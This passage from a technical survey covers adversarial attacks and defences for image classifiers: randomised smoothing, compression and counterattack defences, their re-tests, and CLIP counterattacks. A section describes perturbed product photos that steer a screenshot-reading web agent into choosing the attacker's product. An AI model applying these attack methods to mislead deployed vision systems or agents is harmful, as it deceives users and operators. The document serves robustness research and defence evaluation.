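The earlier figures came from attackers with different levels of knowledge. Guo and colleagues had tested only attackers who did not know the transformation, so their figure of over 60% shows how much that ignorance helped the defense. The 32.8% for random resizing came from an attacker who knew the method but prepared for only a few of the 12,528 possible arrangements. Athalye and colleagues found that this attack had overfitted to those few. Their own attack drew new arrangements as it ran and didn't need to try them all. They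 counted it as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten random draws, so a majority vote over those draws would have failed too.

Adversarial training gave a robust accuracy of about 50% without thermometer encoding, but 30% with it. The encoding had weakened the attacks used during training, so the model never learned to withstand strong ones.

Keeping the transformation secret may not protect it either. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, attacks computed through a single diffusion-based purifier with a budget of 4/255 transferred to eight other corrections with an average success rate of 80.4%. These corrections included a blur, JPEG compression, and noise combined with a filter. However, the classifier was the same one used to compute the attacks.

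### Randomised smoothing

In randomised smoothing, a base classifier f labels many copies of an image, each with random Gaussian noise added, and the smoothed classifier g returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can perturb the image without changing the label g returns.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability that f assigns a noisy copy to the most common class, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then g returns the same class for every perturbation whose ℓ2 norm, or ordinary Euclidean length, is below the certified radius

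R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. For example, suppose that σ = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and that 90% of noisy copies receive one label and 10% another. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) ≈ −1.28, the radius is 0.125 × 2.56 ≈ 0.32.

This radius of 0.32 is small compared with the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Changing all 3,072 values of a 32 × 32 colour image by 8/255 moves it an ℓ2 distance of √3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74, more than five times the radius. If the attacker changes every value by the same amount, the guarantee holds only up to about 1.5/255 per value.

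The guarantee holds because it is calculated for the worst-case classifier. Suppose there are only two classes and an attacker moves the image x by δ. The defender knows only that f labels a share p_A of the noisy copies correctly. The classifier with this property that is most vulnerable to δ has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ, at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. If δ is shorter than this distance, more than half of the noisy copies stay on the correct side and the vote is still right. Every other classifier with the same p_A does at least as well, so the proof requires no assumptions about the network's architecture or training.

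Ford and colleagues used the same distance, σΦ⁻¹(p_A), to estimate how far a clean image lies from an ordinary network's nearest error. Here, the vote is guaranteed not to change within that distance. If f is linear, g is identical to f, so smoothing adds no robustness, as in the earlier example.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it by sampling. For each image, they used 100 noisy copies to guess the most common class and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. Sampling also limits the certified radius to about 3.8σ, even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label. When σ = 0.25, that limit is 0.95, which is too small to certify the whole 8/255 box.

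More noise allows a larger radius but destroys more of the image. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 67%. At a radius of 3.0, they certified 12%, with a clean accuracy of 44%. For these larger images of 224 × 224 pixels, the corner of an 8/255 box is about 12.2 from the original image. Cohen and colleagues also had to train the base classifier on noisy images, because an ordinary classifier may not recognise what is in them.

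A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, and the method was right for 65% of clean images. The method abstains when the vote is close, which happened for 12% of clean images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this rule, since a perturbation just inside the certified radius may bring the vote close enough to a tie to make the method abstain.

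The certified share is a lower bound on robust accuracy within the stated radius, so a better attack cannot overturn it the way Athalye and colleagues overturned the results for other transformations. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later methods that enlarge the radius by adversarially training the base classifier, choose σ to maximise the radius, or use noise of unequal strength to certify a region that extends further in some directions. It also describes a series of negative results on smoothing.

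### Random edits to text

A text classifier can use a similar vote, but the limit on the attacker is then the number of words altered, not the change in brightness. The defender deletes words at random to make many shortened copies, classifies each one, and takes the most common label. Suppose a text has 100 words, each copy keeps ten of them, and the attacker has replaced three words. A copy contains none of the three with probability (90 × 89 × 88)/(100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 73%, so the attacker can affect at most about 27% of the copies. If the classifier would have labeled 78% of the copies of the original text correctly, the correct label still has a majority. The drawback is that the classifier works from only a tenth of the text at a time, and deleting a single "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. Developers have also proposed votes over randomly edited prompts to protect the safeguards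 of language models.

### Learned compression and realistic detail

Neural networks can also learn to compress images, and some of them fill in plausible detail where compression has discarded the original. For example, such a network might replace the exact texture of a tree's leaves with a convincing invented one. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, investigated whether this realism makes compression harder to attack. They suggest that it might, because realistic images resemble the classifier's training data and because the invented detail may obscure the adversarial perturbation.

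In one set of tests on ImageNet, accuracy with ordinary JPEG compression was 70.30% on clean images and 60.76% under an oblivious attack with a budget of 8/255. An adaptive attack reduced accuracy to 0.24% by using BPDA with gradients from a network trained to imitate JPEG.

The learned compressor Hyperprior seemed almost immune to PGD when the attack used the compressor's own gradients. Accuracy was 78.72% in that test, but 0.02% when PGD used gradients from an imitation of the compressor. In a separate test, replacing the compressor's gradients with random numbers barely changed PGD's results, so the original gradients had contained no useful information.

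Another compressor, CRDR, has an adjustable level of realism, which allowed a more direct comparison. With a budget of 8/255 and ten steps of PGD, accuracy was 24.36% at the high setting and 8.56% at the low one. With 400 steps, accuracy fell to 6.46% and 1.52%, so most of the robustness measured with ten steps was due to a weak attack.

The high setting still did better under the longer attack (400 steps with a budget of 4/255), with 19.22% accuracy compared with 7.68% at the low setting. Part of this gap exists without any attack, since clean accuracy was 62.02% at the high setting and 46.14% at the low one. But the high setting also kept a larger share of its clean accuracy, 31% compared with 17%, which suggests that realism has some effect on robustness beyond the difference in clean accuracy.

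Räber and colleagues argue that this effect is not gradient masking, because the loss varies about as unevenly at both settings. But at either setting it varies about six times as much as for the classifier alone, so a better attack might still lower both results. When they put CRDR in front of eleven of the most robust classifiers available, it lowered accuracy in every case.

### Screenshots read by a web agent

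Fixed transformations have also been a common defence for AI agents that read screenshots. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested them on an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B. The agent had to choose a requested product from five on a shop page, and the attacker could alter the photograph of one wrong product by up to 64/255 per pixel. Such a change is visible, but human annotators could still recognise the products.

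The attacker designed some of the perturbations to survive compression, rescaling, noise and blur, without knowing the actual defence. With no defence, these perturbations led the agent to choose the attacker's product on 37 of 60 pages, so it chose correctly on at most 38.3%. JPEG compression at quality 60 gave almost no protection against them, raising the agent's accuracy to only 40.0%.

The range of transformations that the attacker prepares for also matters. In another test, Lin and colleagues attacked photographs with a budget of 8/255 and had the model answer questions about the text in them. With JPEG compression at quality 20, the model's accuracy was 66.9% against attacks prepared for qualities of 60 and above. Accuracy fell to 57.1% when they added an attack prepared for qualities down to 10.

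Lin and colleagues then let the attacker optimise through the defence on each shop page, using BPDA for JPEG and averaging over noise draws for Gaussian noise. Accuracy fell from 40.0% to 8.3% with JPEG, and from 39.6% to 12.1% with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 16/255. With only 60 pages, the margins of error are wide (the 95% interval for JPEG under the adaptive attack is 1.7% to 16.7%), but the drop is far larger than the uncertainty. Each defence reduced clean accuracy by about three percentage points. With a similar loss of clean accuracy, a diffusion-based purifier kept accuracy at 57.5% under the same kind of adaptive attack.

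## Perturbations computed from the classifier's own response

A fixed transformation changes every image by the same rule, so an attacker can prepare for it. A defender can instead use attackers' gradient methods to compute a separate corrective perturbation, called a counterattack, for each image.

Four methods from 2020 and 2021 replace the unknown true label with the classifier's current prediction, the combined losses of all classes, or a second task that needs no labels. The papers that introduced them reported robust accuracies between 51% and 79% on CIFAR-10. Croce and colleagues re-tested all four and found that none made an adversarially trained classifier more robust.

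### Raising confidence in the current prediction

An attack lowers the classifier's confidence in the right class. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, proposed a layer that pushes in the opposite direction. It treats the predicted class ŷ as if it were correct and looks for the perturbation

γ = argmin L(f(x + γ), ŷ).

The classifier then labels x + γ instead of x. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues had used the same kind of step on unattacked images. The layer starts with γ at zero and takes two steps of 0.15 along the sign of the gradient, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. It sets no other limit, so a pixel can change by up to 0.3 (about 76/255), more than nine times the attacker's usual limit of 8/255.

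In the reported results, the layer raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 60.53% to 79.21% on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier and left clean accuracy at 88.25%. Across five such classifiers, the average gain was about 19 percentage points. The layer also seemed to protect an ordinarily trained classifier from NES, an attack that estimates gradients by querying the classifier's scores. With 10,000 queries per image, accuracy under NES was 4.8% without the layer and 72.7% with it.

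In principle, however, the layer cannot change the predicted class, because it only strengthens the class that already has the highest score. If an attack has made the classifier mistake a cat for a dog, the layer makes the classifier more confident that the image shows a dog. Alfarra and colleagues use this property to explain why accuracy on clean images hardly changes, but it holds for attacked images too. Croce and colleagues occasionally saw the label change, which they attribute to numerical inaccuracy. The changes disappeared with smaller steps.

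The classifier therefore makes the same mistakes with the layer as without it, and the measured gain came from gradient masking. The linear example from earlier shows how. Suppose a logistic function turns the score into a probability, and the layer changes each of the 100 values by 0.3. This moves the score 3.0 further from zero, in whichever direction it already lies. An attacker who has lowered the score from 0.5 to 0.05 is 90% of the way to the decision boundary:

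- Without the layer, the probability of the right class falls from 62% to 51%.
- With the layer, it falls from 97.1% to 95.5%.

The loss is now almost flat until the input crosses the boundary, where the probability suddenly drops from 95% to 5%. In a deep network, the confidence can be so close to 100% that PGD has no useful gradient and Square Attack, which compares scores, finds no usable difference between them.

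An attack that uses only the predicted label avoids this problem. Croce and colleagues ran RayS, an attack of this type, with 10,000 queries per image and measured 66.6% accuracy both with and without the layer. They then computed perturbations on the static model and transferred them to the defended one, and measured 63.7% accuracy on both models. Alfarra and colleagues had also tried label-only attacks. They reported 86.0% accuracy with and without the layer, which is so close to the clean accuracy that their attacks can hardly have worked.

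Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that any perturbation that fools the static model also fools the defended one. They call full knowledge of the defence the least realistic setting, since many commercial services let users see only a model's outputs. They also prove that the query-based attack SimBA needs more queries against the layer, assuming the layer moves the image along the same direction as the attack. The proof shows only that this attack takes longer, not that the layer removes any adversarial examples. The RayS attack undermines their argument about realism, because it needs neither the model's weights nor its scores.

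### Raising the loss on every class

Hedge Defense, the main method of Wu and colleagues, can change the predicted class. Given an image x′ that may have been attacked, it looks for a nearby image x″ that maximises the cross-entropy summed over all C classes:

maximise L(f(x″), 1) + L(f(x″), 2) + … + L(f(x″), C), with ‖x″ − x′‖∞ ≤ 8/255.

It starts from a random point within this budget and takes 20 PGD steps of size 4/255.

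One of their experiments shows why the method doesn't attack the current prediction. They took 8,492 images that an adversarially trained classifier had classified correctly, and PGD made it misclassify 2,908 of them. They then attacked the predicted class of every image. This corrected 1,928 of the 2,908 misclassified images, but it also made the classifier misclassify 2,551 of the other 5,584. A defender can't tell the two groups apart, so attacking every prediction would lower accuracy overall.

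Wu and colleagues argue that raising the loss on all classes avoids most of this harm, because adversarial training makes the true class's score less sensitive to changes in the input. The true class then has a smaller local Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the score and the change in the input that causes it. Raising the loss on all classes should therefore lower the wrong classes' scores more. Their measurements are consistent with this explanation, since the wrong class was generally more sensitive when Hedge Defense corrected an error, and the true class was generally more sensitive when it made a correct prediction wrong.

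They illustrate the argument with a classifier whose input is a single number x. The true class is positive if x is above zero and negative if it is below. On either side of zero, the true class's score changes slowly with x, while the wrong class's score changes fast. Suppose training has misplaced the decision boundary at 0.3, and both attacker and defender can move x by 1:

1. The attacker moves a positive input from 1.2 to 0.2, and the classifier calls it negative.
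2. The defender moves x in the direction that lowers the sum of the two scores. The negative class's score is steeper, so this direction is to the right.
3. The input returns to 1.2, and the classifier calls it positive again.

The correction works because the slopes still change at the true boundary, even though the learned boundary has moved. It cannot help with inputs that start within 1 of zero because, as in the earlier linear example, an attacked negative input can then look exactly like an unattacked positive one.

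This illustration lowers the raw scores, whereas Hedge Defense raises the cross-entropy, and this difference changes the outcome when there are two classes. If the classifier gives one class a probability p, the two losses add up to −log p − log(1 − p). This sum is smallest at p = 1/2 and grows as p moves toward 0 or 1, so small steps that raise it push an attacked input further into the wrong class. With only two classes, Hedge Defense would behave like the anti-adversary layer, apart from the effect of its random start.

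With more classes, the method can correct a prediction. The slope of the summed loss with respect to the logit of class k is C·pₖ − 1, so on CIFAR-10 the method tends to raise the logit of every class with a probability above 10%. If the wrong class has 50% and the true class 40%, the slopes are 4 and 3. Both logits rise, and the true class can overtake the wrong one if its logit responds more strongly to the pixel changes. Wu and colleagues describe this as moving the image away from uncertain predictions, because the summed loss measures how far the predicted probabilities are from uniform.

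The reported gains depended on the attack. On one adversarially trained classifier, Hedge Defense raised accuracy from 54.47% to 69.98% against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which widens the gap between the logits of the wrong and true classes. Against PGD, it raised accuracy only from 55.83% to 58.99%. Wu and colleagues also tested a stronger classifier against nine attacks, counting an image as robust only if all nine failed. On this measure, accuracy rose from 63.22% to 65.70%. The ordinarily trained classifier stayed at zero, as expected from the argument about adversarial training.

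All these attacks were oblivious to the defence. Wu and colleagues also tried attacking the defence itself, first by adding a defensive step after each step of the attack. Measured accuracy rose above 80%, which means the attack had failed, since an attacker who knows about the defence should do at least as well as one who doesn't. They then used BPDA with the identity as the replacement function, and one classifier's accuracy fell from 66.38% to 65.78%, still above the static model's 63.17%.

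That second attack ignored the random start. Croce and colleagues added EOT to average over it and used APGD, the self-tuning version of PGD from AutoAttack. They ran only five steps of Hedge Defense while computing the attack, then tested the result on the full 20-step version. Robust accuracy was 61.0%, compared with 63.0% for the static model. The defence made almost no difference on two other classifiers. Robust accuracy was 59.2% with and without it on one, and 45.2% with it and 45.0% without it on the other. The two-point loss is 20 images out of 1,000, so these results are better evidence that Hedge Defense gives no benefit than that it does harm.

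### Repairing a second task

The other two methods use the loss on a second task that needs no labels, an approach called self-supervision. In *Online Adversarial Purification based on Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), Shi, Holtz and Mishne train one network to do both jobs. The classifier and the second task share most of their layers, and training minimises the sum

L_cls + α · L_aux,

where L_cls is the classification loss, L_aux is the loss on the second task, and α sets the balance between them. The method therefore needs a specially trained classifier. When an image arrives, the defender runs PGD in reverse, taking five small steps that lower L_aux.

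Shi and colleagues tested three tasks:

- **Reconstruction:** rebuild the image from the network's internal representation. The loss is the squared difference between the image and its reconstruction.
- **Rotation:** recognise whether the image has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. This is useless for data that look the same in every orientation.
- **Label consistency:** give two randomly altered copies of the image the same logits. The loss is the squared difference between the two sets of logits.

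The defender does not know the size of the attacker's perturbation, so the method tries several budgets for each image and keeps the smallest one that minimises L_aux. Shi and colleagues found that L_aux stops falling at a budget slightly above the attacker's, so the chosen budget is a fair estimate of the attack's size. The slight overestimate improved accuracy because they had trained the network on noisy images.

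Label consistency worked best on CIFAR-10, but if the classifier gives both copies of an attacked image the same wrong logits, the loss is zero and the method makes no correction. Shi and colleagues designed an attack on both tasks at once and reported that their method withstood it. But when Croce and colleagues attacked the whole chain of corrected images, as described earlier, with 1,000 steps of APGD, accuracy fell to 3.7%. The static model, which had no adversarial training, had a robust accuracy of zero, so the correction did add some robustness.

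Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*, leave the classifier unchanged. They add a small network that takes the classifier's last internal features and turns them into a list of numbers z. They train it on clean images so that altered copies of the same image get similar values of z and different images get different ones. The alterations are random crops, colour changes and conversion to grey. For two copies i and j of the same image, the contrastive loss is

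L_s = −log [ exp(cos(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(cos(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ],

averaged over pairs. Here cos measures similarity, k runs over copies of the image and of other images, and τ controls how sharply the loss separates similar from dissimilar features.

Mao and colleagues found that attacks on the classifier also raise this loss, although the attacker never targets it. Their correction adds a little random noise, then takes 40 gradient steps to lower the loss, keeping the total change within a fixed limit. They did not blur any of the copies, because doing so led to corrections that made images too smooth.

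They argue that an attacker who knows about the correction is in a "lose-lose situation". To stop the correction from undoing the attack, the attacker must keep the contrastive loss L_s low while raising the classification loss L_c, for example by maximising L_c − λL_s. This makes the attack less effective at fooling the classifier. They also prove that correct self-supervision can raise an upper bound on accuracy, but this does not guarantee higher accuracy.

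The first argument is weak because it assumes that the attacker must keep the contrastive loss low. An attack succeeds if the classifier mislabels the corrected image, whatever the loss was before the correction. Croce and colleagues therefore optimised directly for that outcome, using APGD with BPDA and 16 random draws per step. Accuracy was then one percentage point lower than without the correction. When they fixed the random draws, so that the attacker knew them, accuracy fell by another two points, to 56.4%.

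The re-test also cast doubt on the source of the original gain. In the published code, the "other images" in the contrastive loss are the rest of the batch, which the attacker has also perturbed. Croce and colleagues wrote a version that used separate images hidden from the attacker, and it gave no improvement even against attacks transferred from the static model. Their main test used batches of 50 images instead of 512 to save memory, which may have weakened the defence, but they could still reproduce the published results for transferred attacks at that size.

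### The nine defences side by side

Croce and colleagues covered five further defences. Two use a discriminator, a network that distinguishes attacked images from clean ones, and change the image until the discriminator classifies it as clean. One adds the discriminator to an existing classifier, and the other trains the two together. The third defence is a score-based purifier, which uses a generative model. The remaining two change the classifier's internal state, one by adjusting its activations and the other by adding layers that solve a differential equation.

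The budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10, except for the adjusted activations, where it is 2/255. Time is how long it takes to classify an image, relative to the static model.

| Defence | Reported | Re-tested | Static model | Strongest attack in the re-test | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-adversary layer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | RayS | 8× |
| Hedge Defense | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | Transferred APGD with BPDA and EOT | 46× |
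| Contrastive reversal (Mao) | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | APGD with BPDA and EOT | 407× |
| Self-supervised purification (Shi) | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | APGD with BPDA along the chain | 518× |
| Added discriminator | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | APGD with BPDA | 40× |
| Jointly trained discriminator | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | APGD | 4× |
| Score-based purification | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | APGD with EOT | 176× |
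| Adjusted activations | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | APGD with BPDA | 59× |
| Differential-equation layers | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | Transferred APGD | 2× |

The table lists the anti-adversary layer's accuracy under RayS, but transferred perturbations reduced it further, to 63.7%. Croce and colleagues measured the 34.5% for the adjusted activations by repeating the designers' own test, on which the designers had reported 50%.

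All four defences that improved on their static model started from a model with robust accuracy below 8%. The other five started from a model that was already robust, and they left its accuracy unchanged or lowered it. An operator can get higher robust accuracy from adversarial training alone than from any of the four defences that improved, with no extra computation per image at inference.

A result on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, shows why the choice of static model matters. With a budget of 12/255, adding the discriminator raised the static model's robust accuracy from 10.5% to 29.1%, though a longer attack reduced this to 25.0%. Croce and colleagues report that standard adversarial training can give a classifier more than 40% robust accuracy on the same task, so the correction only partly made up for a badly trained model.

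The designers of the adjusted activations had argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible because the attacker would have to drive every adjustment to zero. As with contrastive reversal, this was one possible way of defeating the defence but not a necessary one. Croce and colleagues left the adjustments as they were and searched for images that the adjusted classifier still got wrong.

Running time limits the use of these methods even without an attacker. Self-supervised purification tries eleven budgets with five steps each, and each step processes two copies of the image, so it needs 110 forward and backward passes before classifying the image. At 518 times the running time, a server that could label 1,000 images a second would label about two.

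### Clean images in a transfer test

Many of the original results came from transfer tests, in which the evaluator attacks the static model and runs the defended model on the resulting images. Such tests can overestimate robustness because AutoAttack returns many images unchanged, and the number of these clean images increases with the static model's robustness.

The classifier behind the 65.7% for Hedge Defense labelled about 89% of clean images correctly and about 63% under attack. Out of 100 images, AutoAttack would therefore return about 26 with a perturbation. It would return the other 74 unchanged, because it failed to fool the classifier on 63 and the classifier already got 11 wrong. The defence can correct predictions on the 26 perturbed images, and it rarely spoils those on the 63 robust ones, which reach it unperturbed.

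Even an unsuccessful perturbation usually moves the image closer to the decision boundary, and a correction can then push it across. A second drawback of AutoAttack in such a test is that it does not try to make the classifier more confident in the wrong answer once the label has changed. The images it does perturb may therefore lie just past the boundary, where they are easiest to correct.

Croce and colleagues separated these effects for Hedge Defense, again using a classifier with a static robust accuracy of 63.0%:

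- When the attack returned only its successful perturbations, accuracy with the defence was 69.2%.
- When it returned the perturbation with the highest loss for every image, accuracy was 65.9%.
- When the attack also took account of the defence, accuracy was about 61%.

More than half of the apparent 6.2-point gain thus came from how the software returned its results, and the rest disappeared once the attacker knew about the defence.

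The published figures already contained a warning sign. AutoAttack should lower accuracy at least as much as ordinary PGD, but Mao and colleagues measured 67.79% accuracy under AutoAttack, 64.64% under 50-step PGD, and 63.83% under the Carlini–Wagner attack. The results of Wu and colleagues often show the same reversal.

### How to test a counterattack

No single attack was best against all nine defences, so Croce and colleagues recommend a series of tests:

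1. **Transfer attacks from the static model and from other models.** Keep the perturbations that failed to change the label, instead of replacing them with clean images.
2. **Run black-box attacks on both versions of the model.** Use at least one that relies on scores, such as Square Attack, and one that relies only on labels, such as RayS. The defended model should be more robust than the static one.
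3. **Attack the complete system with its own gradients.** APGD with several losses and restarts was reliable in most cases. Modern software can often compute gradients through the entire correction, so an approximation may be unnecessary.
4. **If those gradients fail, use BPDA and try several replacements.** The identity is the simplest, but the gradients at intermediate images worked better against self-supervised purification.
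5. **Remove the effect of randomness.** Either average over many draws with EOT or fix the random seed.
6. **Design an attack for the specific defence.** It should be stronger than the attacks that ignore the defence. If it is weaker, the attack needs more work.

The score-based purifier shows the value of the third recommendation. Its designers had evaluated it using BPDA with the identity, although every operation in the purifier had a usable gradient. Ten steps of APGD with the true gradients and 200 random draws per step reduced accuracy from 69.7% to 33.7%.

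The sixth would have raised doubts about several defences before publication. The added discriminator, for example, had been tested against an adaptive attack that combined the classification loss with the discriminator's output, and this attack did no more damage than one that ignored the discriminator.

Croce and colleagues still consider correction at test time promising. They recommend weighing any gain in robustness against the extra computation, and suggest that this computation could become an advantage if it forced the attacker to use even more.

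### Later counterattacks

Researchers have since applied counterattacks to CLIP, and others have looked for better signals within ordinary classifiers. *Fight Perturbations with Perturbations* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2021) measures how much each neuron in one layer contributes to the predicted class by multiplying the neuron's output by the gradient of the class's confidence with respect to that output. On average over 500 images, several kinds of attack weakened the neurons that had contributed most and strengthened those that had contributed least.

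Chen and colleagues' defence reverses this pattern by changing the image instead of the neurons. It prepares a set of inverse perturbations from clean images, then picks one for each new image based on how the neurons in the middle of the ranking behave. They tested it against 13 attacks and report a success rate about 1.45 times that of the best earlier defences, in about a sixth of the time. Choosing from a prepared set has no usable gradient, so it is especially important to test this design with BPDA and label-only attacks.

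*The Enemy of My Enemy Is My Friend* (2023) applies the idea during training instead of at test time. The paper reports that images the classifier already gets wrong tend to produce adversarial examples with a higher loss, which can disrupt adversarial training. It therefore adds "inverse adversarial examples" to training. A classifier trained this way needs no correction step at test time, so evaluators can apply the standard tests for static models.

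Yeh, Yu and Lu (2025), in *Test-Time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost*, follow up the suggestion of making attacks require more computation. They first used the true labels to move CIFAR-10 training images five steps in the direction that lowers the loss, which raised an ordinary classifier's robust accuracy from 0.18% to 96.78%. This shows how effective a corrective perturbation can be when the label is known.

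Yeh and colleagues train a purifier that needs the true labels during training but not afterwards. Its input is an attacked image, and its training target is the clean image after it has moved a further K steps away from the attack. Against oblivious PGD, accuracy rose from 73.13% with K = 0 to 86.10% with K = 1, but fell to 56.21% with K = 7. Under BPDA, on a different classifier, accuracy was only 47.37% with K = 0 and 56.34% with K = 1.

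The full defence combines this purifier with a diffusion model and processes each image along two paths, so an adaptive attacker must compute gradients through both. A PGD attack with EOT took about 6.3 hours per image, compared with about one hour for an existing single-path purifier. Robust accuracy was 53.12% for the new defence and 46.88% for the existing one. These percentages correspond to 17 and 15 images out of 32, which suggests that the test set was very small and the difference may be due to chance.

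The new defence scored 93.75% against another attack, but Yeh and colleagues explain that this attack follows only one of the two paths. It was therefore not fully adapted to the defence, so the much lower figure under PGD with EOT is the relevant one. They acknowledge that their results may overestimate robustness because the attacks used approximate gradients. Their comparison of non-adaptive results still lists the anti-adversary layer at 79.21%, three years after RayS reduced that figure to 66.6%.

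## Counterattacks for image-and-text models

Developers build CLIP, the model that matches images with text, into many larger systems that classify, search or describe images. CLIP contains two networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the content. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. To classify a photograph, a user writes a short prompt for every candidate class, such as "a photo of a beagle", and CLIP picks the class

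ŷ = argmaxₖ cos(E(x), Tₖ),

where E(x) is the embedding of the image, Tₖ is the embedding of the prompt for class k, and the cosine measures how closely the two point in the same direction. This is zero-shot classification, because CLIP needs no training examples from the classes it has to tell apart.

CLIP is also very easy to attack. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, used PGD with ten steps and a budget of only 1/255, and CLIP's average accuracy over 16 datasets fell from 61.5% to 2.7%. Adversarial training makes CLIP more robust but much less accurate on clean images. TeCoA, which fine-tunes CLIP's image network on attacked images, had 26.5% accuracy under the same attack and 40.3% on clean images. A correction at test time might avoid most of the loss in clean accuracy.

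### False stability and the first counterattack

Xing and colleagues' method, test-time counterattack (TTC), starts from an observation about noise. They added random noise n to an image and measured how far its embedding moved, relative to the embedding's length:

τ = ‖E(x + n) − E(x)‖ / ‖E(x)‖.

Attacked images had unusually low values of τ with noise of up to 1/255 or 4/255 per pixel. With stronger noise, their values rose steeply, while those of clean images rose steadily. Xing and colleagues call this false stability, and it is the opposite of what Wu and colleagues found in ordinary classifiers.

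The supplement to *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* explains false stability with a first-order approximation. Faint random noise n moves the embedding by about J·n, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the embedding with respect to the pixels. The supplement argues that the embedding should barely move after a PGD attack, because PGD moves the image in the direction that raises the loss fastest and random noise has only a tiny component in that direction. This argument is incomplete, because random noise also has only a tiny component in any single direction at a clean image. The average squared movement is proportional to the sum of the squared entries of J, so false stability requires the attack to end at a point where that sum is smaller than at the clean image. The argument does not show why it would be.

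TTC uses false stability to decide when to act:

1. Add random noise of up to 4/255 per pixel and compute τ.
2. If τ is at least 0.2, treat the image as unattacked and classify it with the noise still on it.
3. Otherwise, start from the noise and take gradient steps that increase ‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖, keeping δ within 4/255.
4. Average the perturbations from all the steps, giving later ones exponentially more weight. With two steps, the starting noise counts for 1.6% of the average, the first step for 11.7% and the second for 86.7%.

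The counterattack only moves the image's embedding away from its starting position, without using any label, even the predicted one. This relies on the assumption that an attacked image is trapped in a region where predictions are wrong, and that leaving the region will restore the right answer.

Against ten-step PGD at 1/255, TTC raised average accuracy from 2.7% to 39.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 61.5% to 59.8%. Random noise of the same size raised accuracy under attack to only 3.9%, so the gradient steps matter. Clean accuracy fell more on ImageNet, by ten percentage points, because many clean ImageNet images also have a τ below 0.2. Raising the τ threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 increased robust accuracy to 44.5% but lowered clean accuracy to 47.8%. Reducing it to 0.1 kept clean accuracy at 61.5% but left robust accuracy at 18.1%.

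These attacks were oblivious, as were those behind most of the results that follow.

Adding TTC to a fine-tuned model helped less, raising TeCoA's robust accuracy from 26.5% to 29.1%. Xing and colleagues found that adversarial fine-tuning makes the image network far less sensitive to changes in the pixels, so the counterattack has less effect. TeCoA's 26.5% is also not comparable to the 39.2% for TTC on ordinary CLIP, because TeCoA's figure is for an attacker who targets the complete system, while TTC's assumes the attacker doesn't know about the counterattack.

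### Where to push the embedding

Moving away from a wrong answer does not guarantee moving towards the right one. Su and Balogh (2025) raise this objection to TTC in *ATAC*, and several successors to TTC are designed to find a better direction.

The smallest change is in DOC, short for directional orthogonal counterattack, from Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Diversifying Counterattacks*. They argue that TTC's gradient steps explore too narrow a region around the attacked image. At every step, DOC draws a random vector, removes the part that lies along the gradient g, and adds the remainder r⊥:

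d = g + λ · r⊥,

where λ sets the strength of the random part. It then blends d with the directions of earlier steps, so that the search doesn't turn abruptly. Against ten-step PGD at 4/255, average accuracy over 16 datasets was 31.0% with DOC and 21.2% with TTC.

DOC also replaces TTC's yes-or-no rule with a sliding weight, based on how far noise shifts the embedding's direction. When Jiang and colleagues tested the two changes separately, the new search directions produced nearly all the gain in robustness, and the new weight raised clean accuracy by about 2.6 points. Their description of the weight is inconsistent. The text treats images that are stable under noise as clean, but the formula gives those images the strongest counterattack, which would suit adversarial images with false stability.

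ATAC, by Su and Balogh, looks for the direction by altering the image. It flips the image once and rotates it by 15 and 30 degrees each way, then records how the embedding of each altered copy differs from that of the original. For a clean image, these five differences point in scattered directions. For an attacked image they tend to agree, presumably because flipping and rotating disrupt the attacker's perturbation and let the embedding drift back. If the average cosine between the differences and their mean exceeds 0.85, ATAC shifts the embedding by seven times the mean difference. (The published formula subtracts the copies' embeddings from the original one, which would push the embedding away from the copies. The stated aim requires the reverse.)

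ATAC needs no gradients because it corrects the embedding instead of the pixels. It processed 1,000 images in 18.4 seconds, compared with 20.7 seconds for TTC and 3.6 seconds for CLIP alone. Against ten-step PGD at 4/255, ATAC reached an average accuracy of 80.9% over 13 datasets, while TTC reached 19.7%. ATAC's result is higher than CLIP's accuracy on the same images before the attack, but much of it is an artefact of the test.

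Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, argue that TTC depends too heavily on the one image the attacker has corrupted. Their method, MAC, makes several copies of the image with small rotations, shifts, blurs and colour changes, runs a counterattack on each, and averages the resulting similarities to the class prompts.

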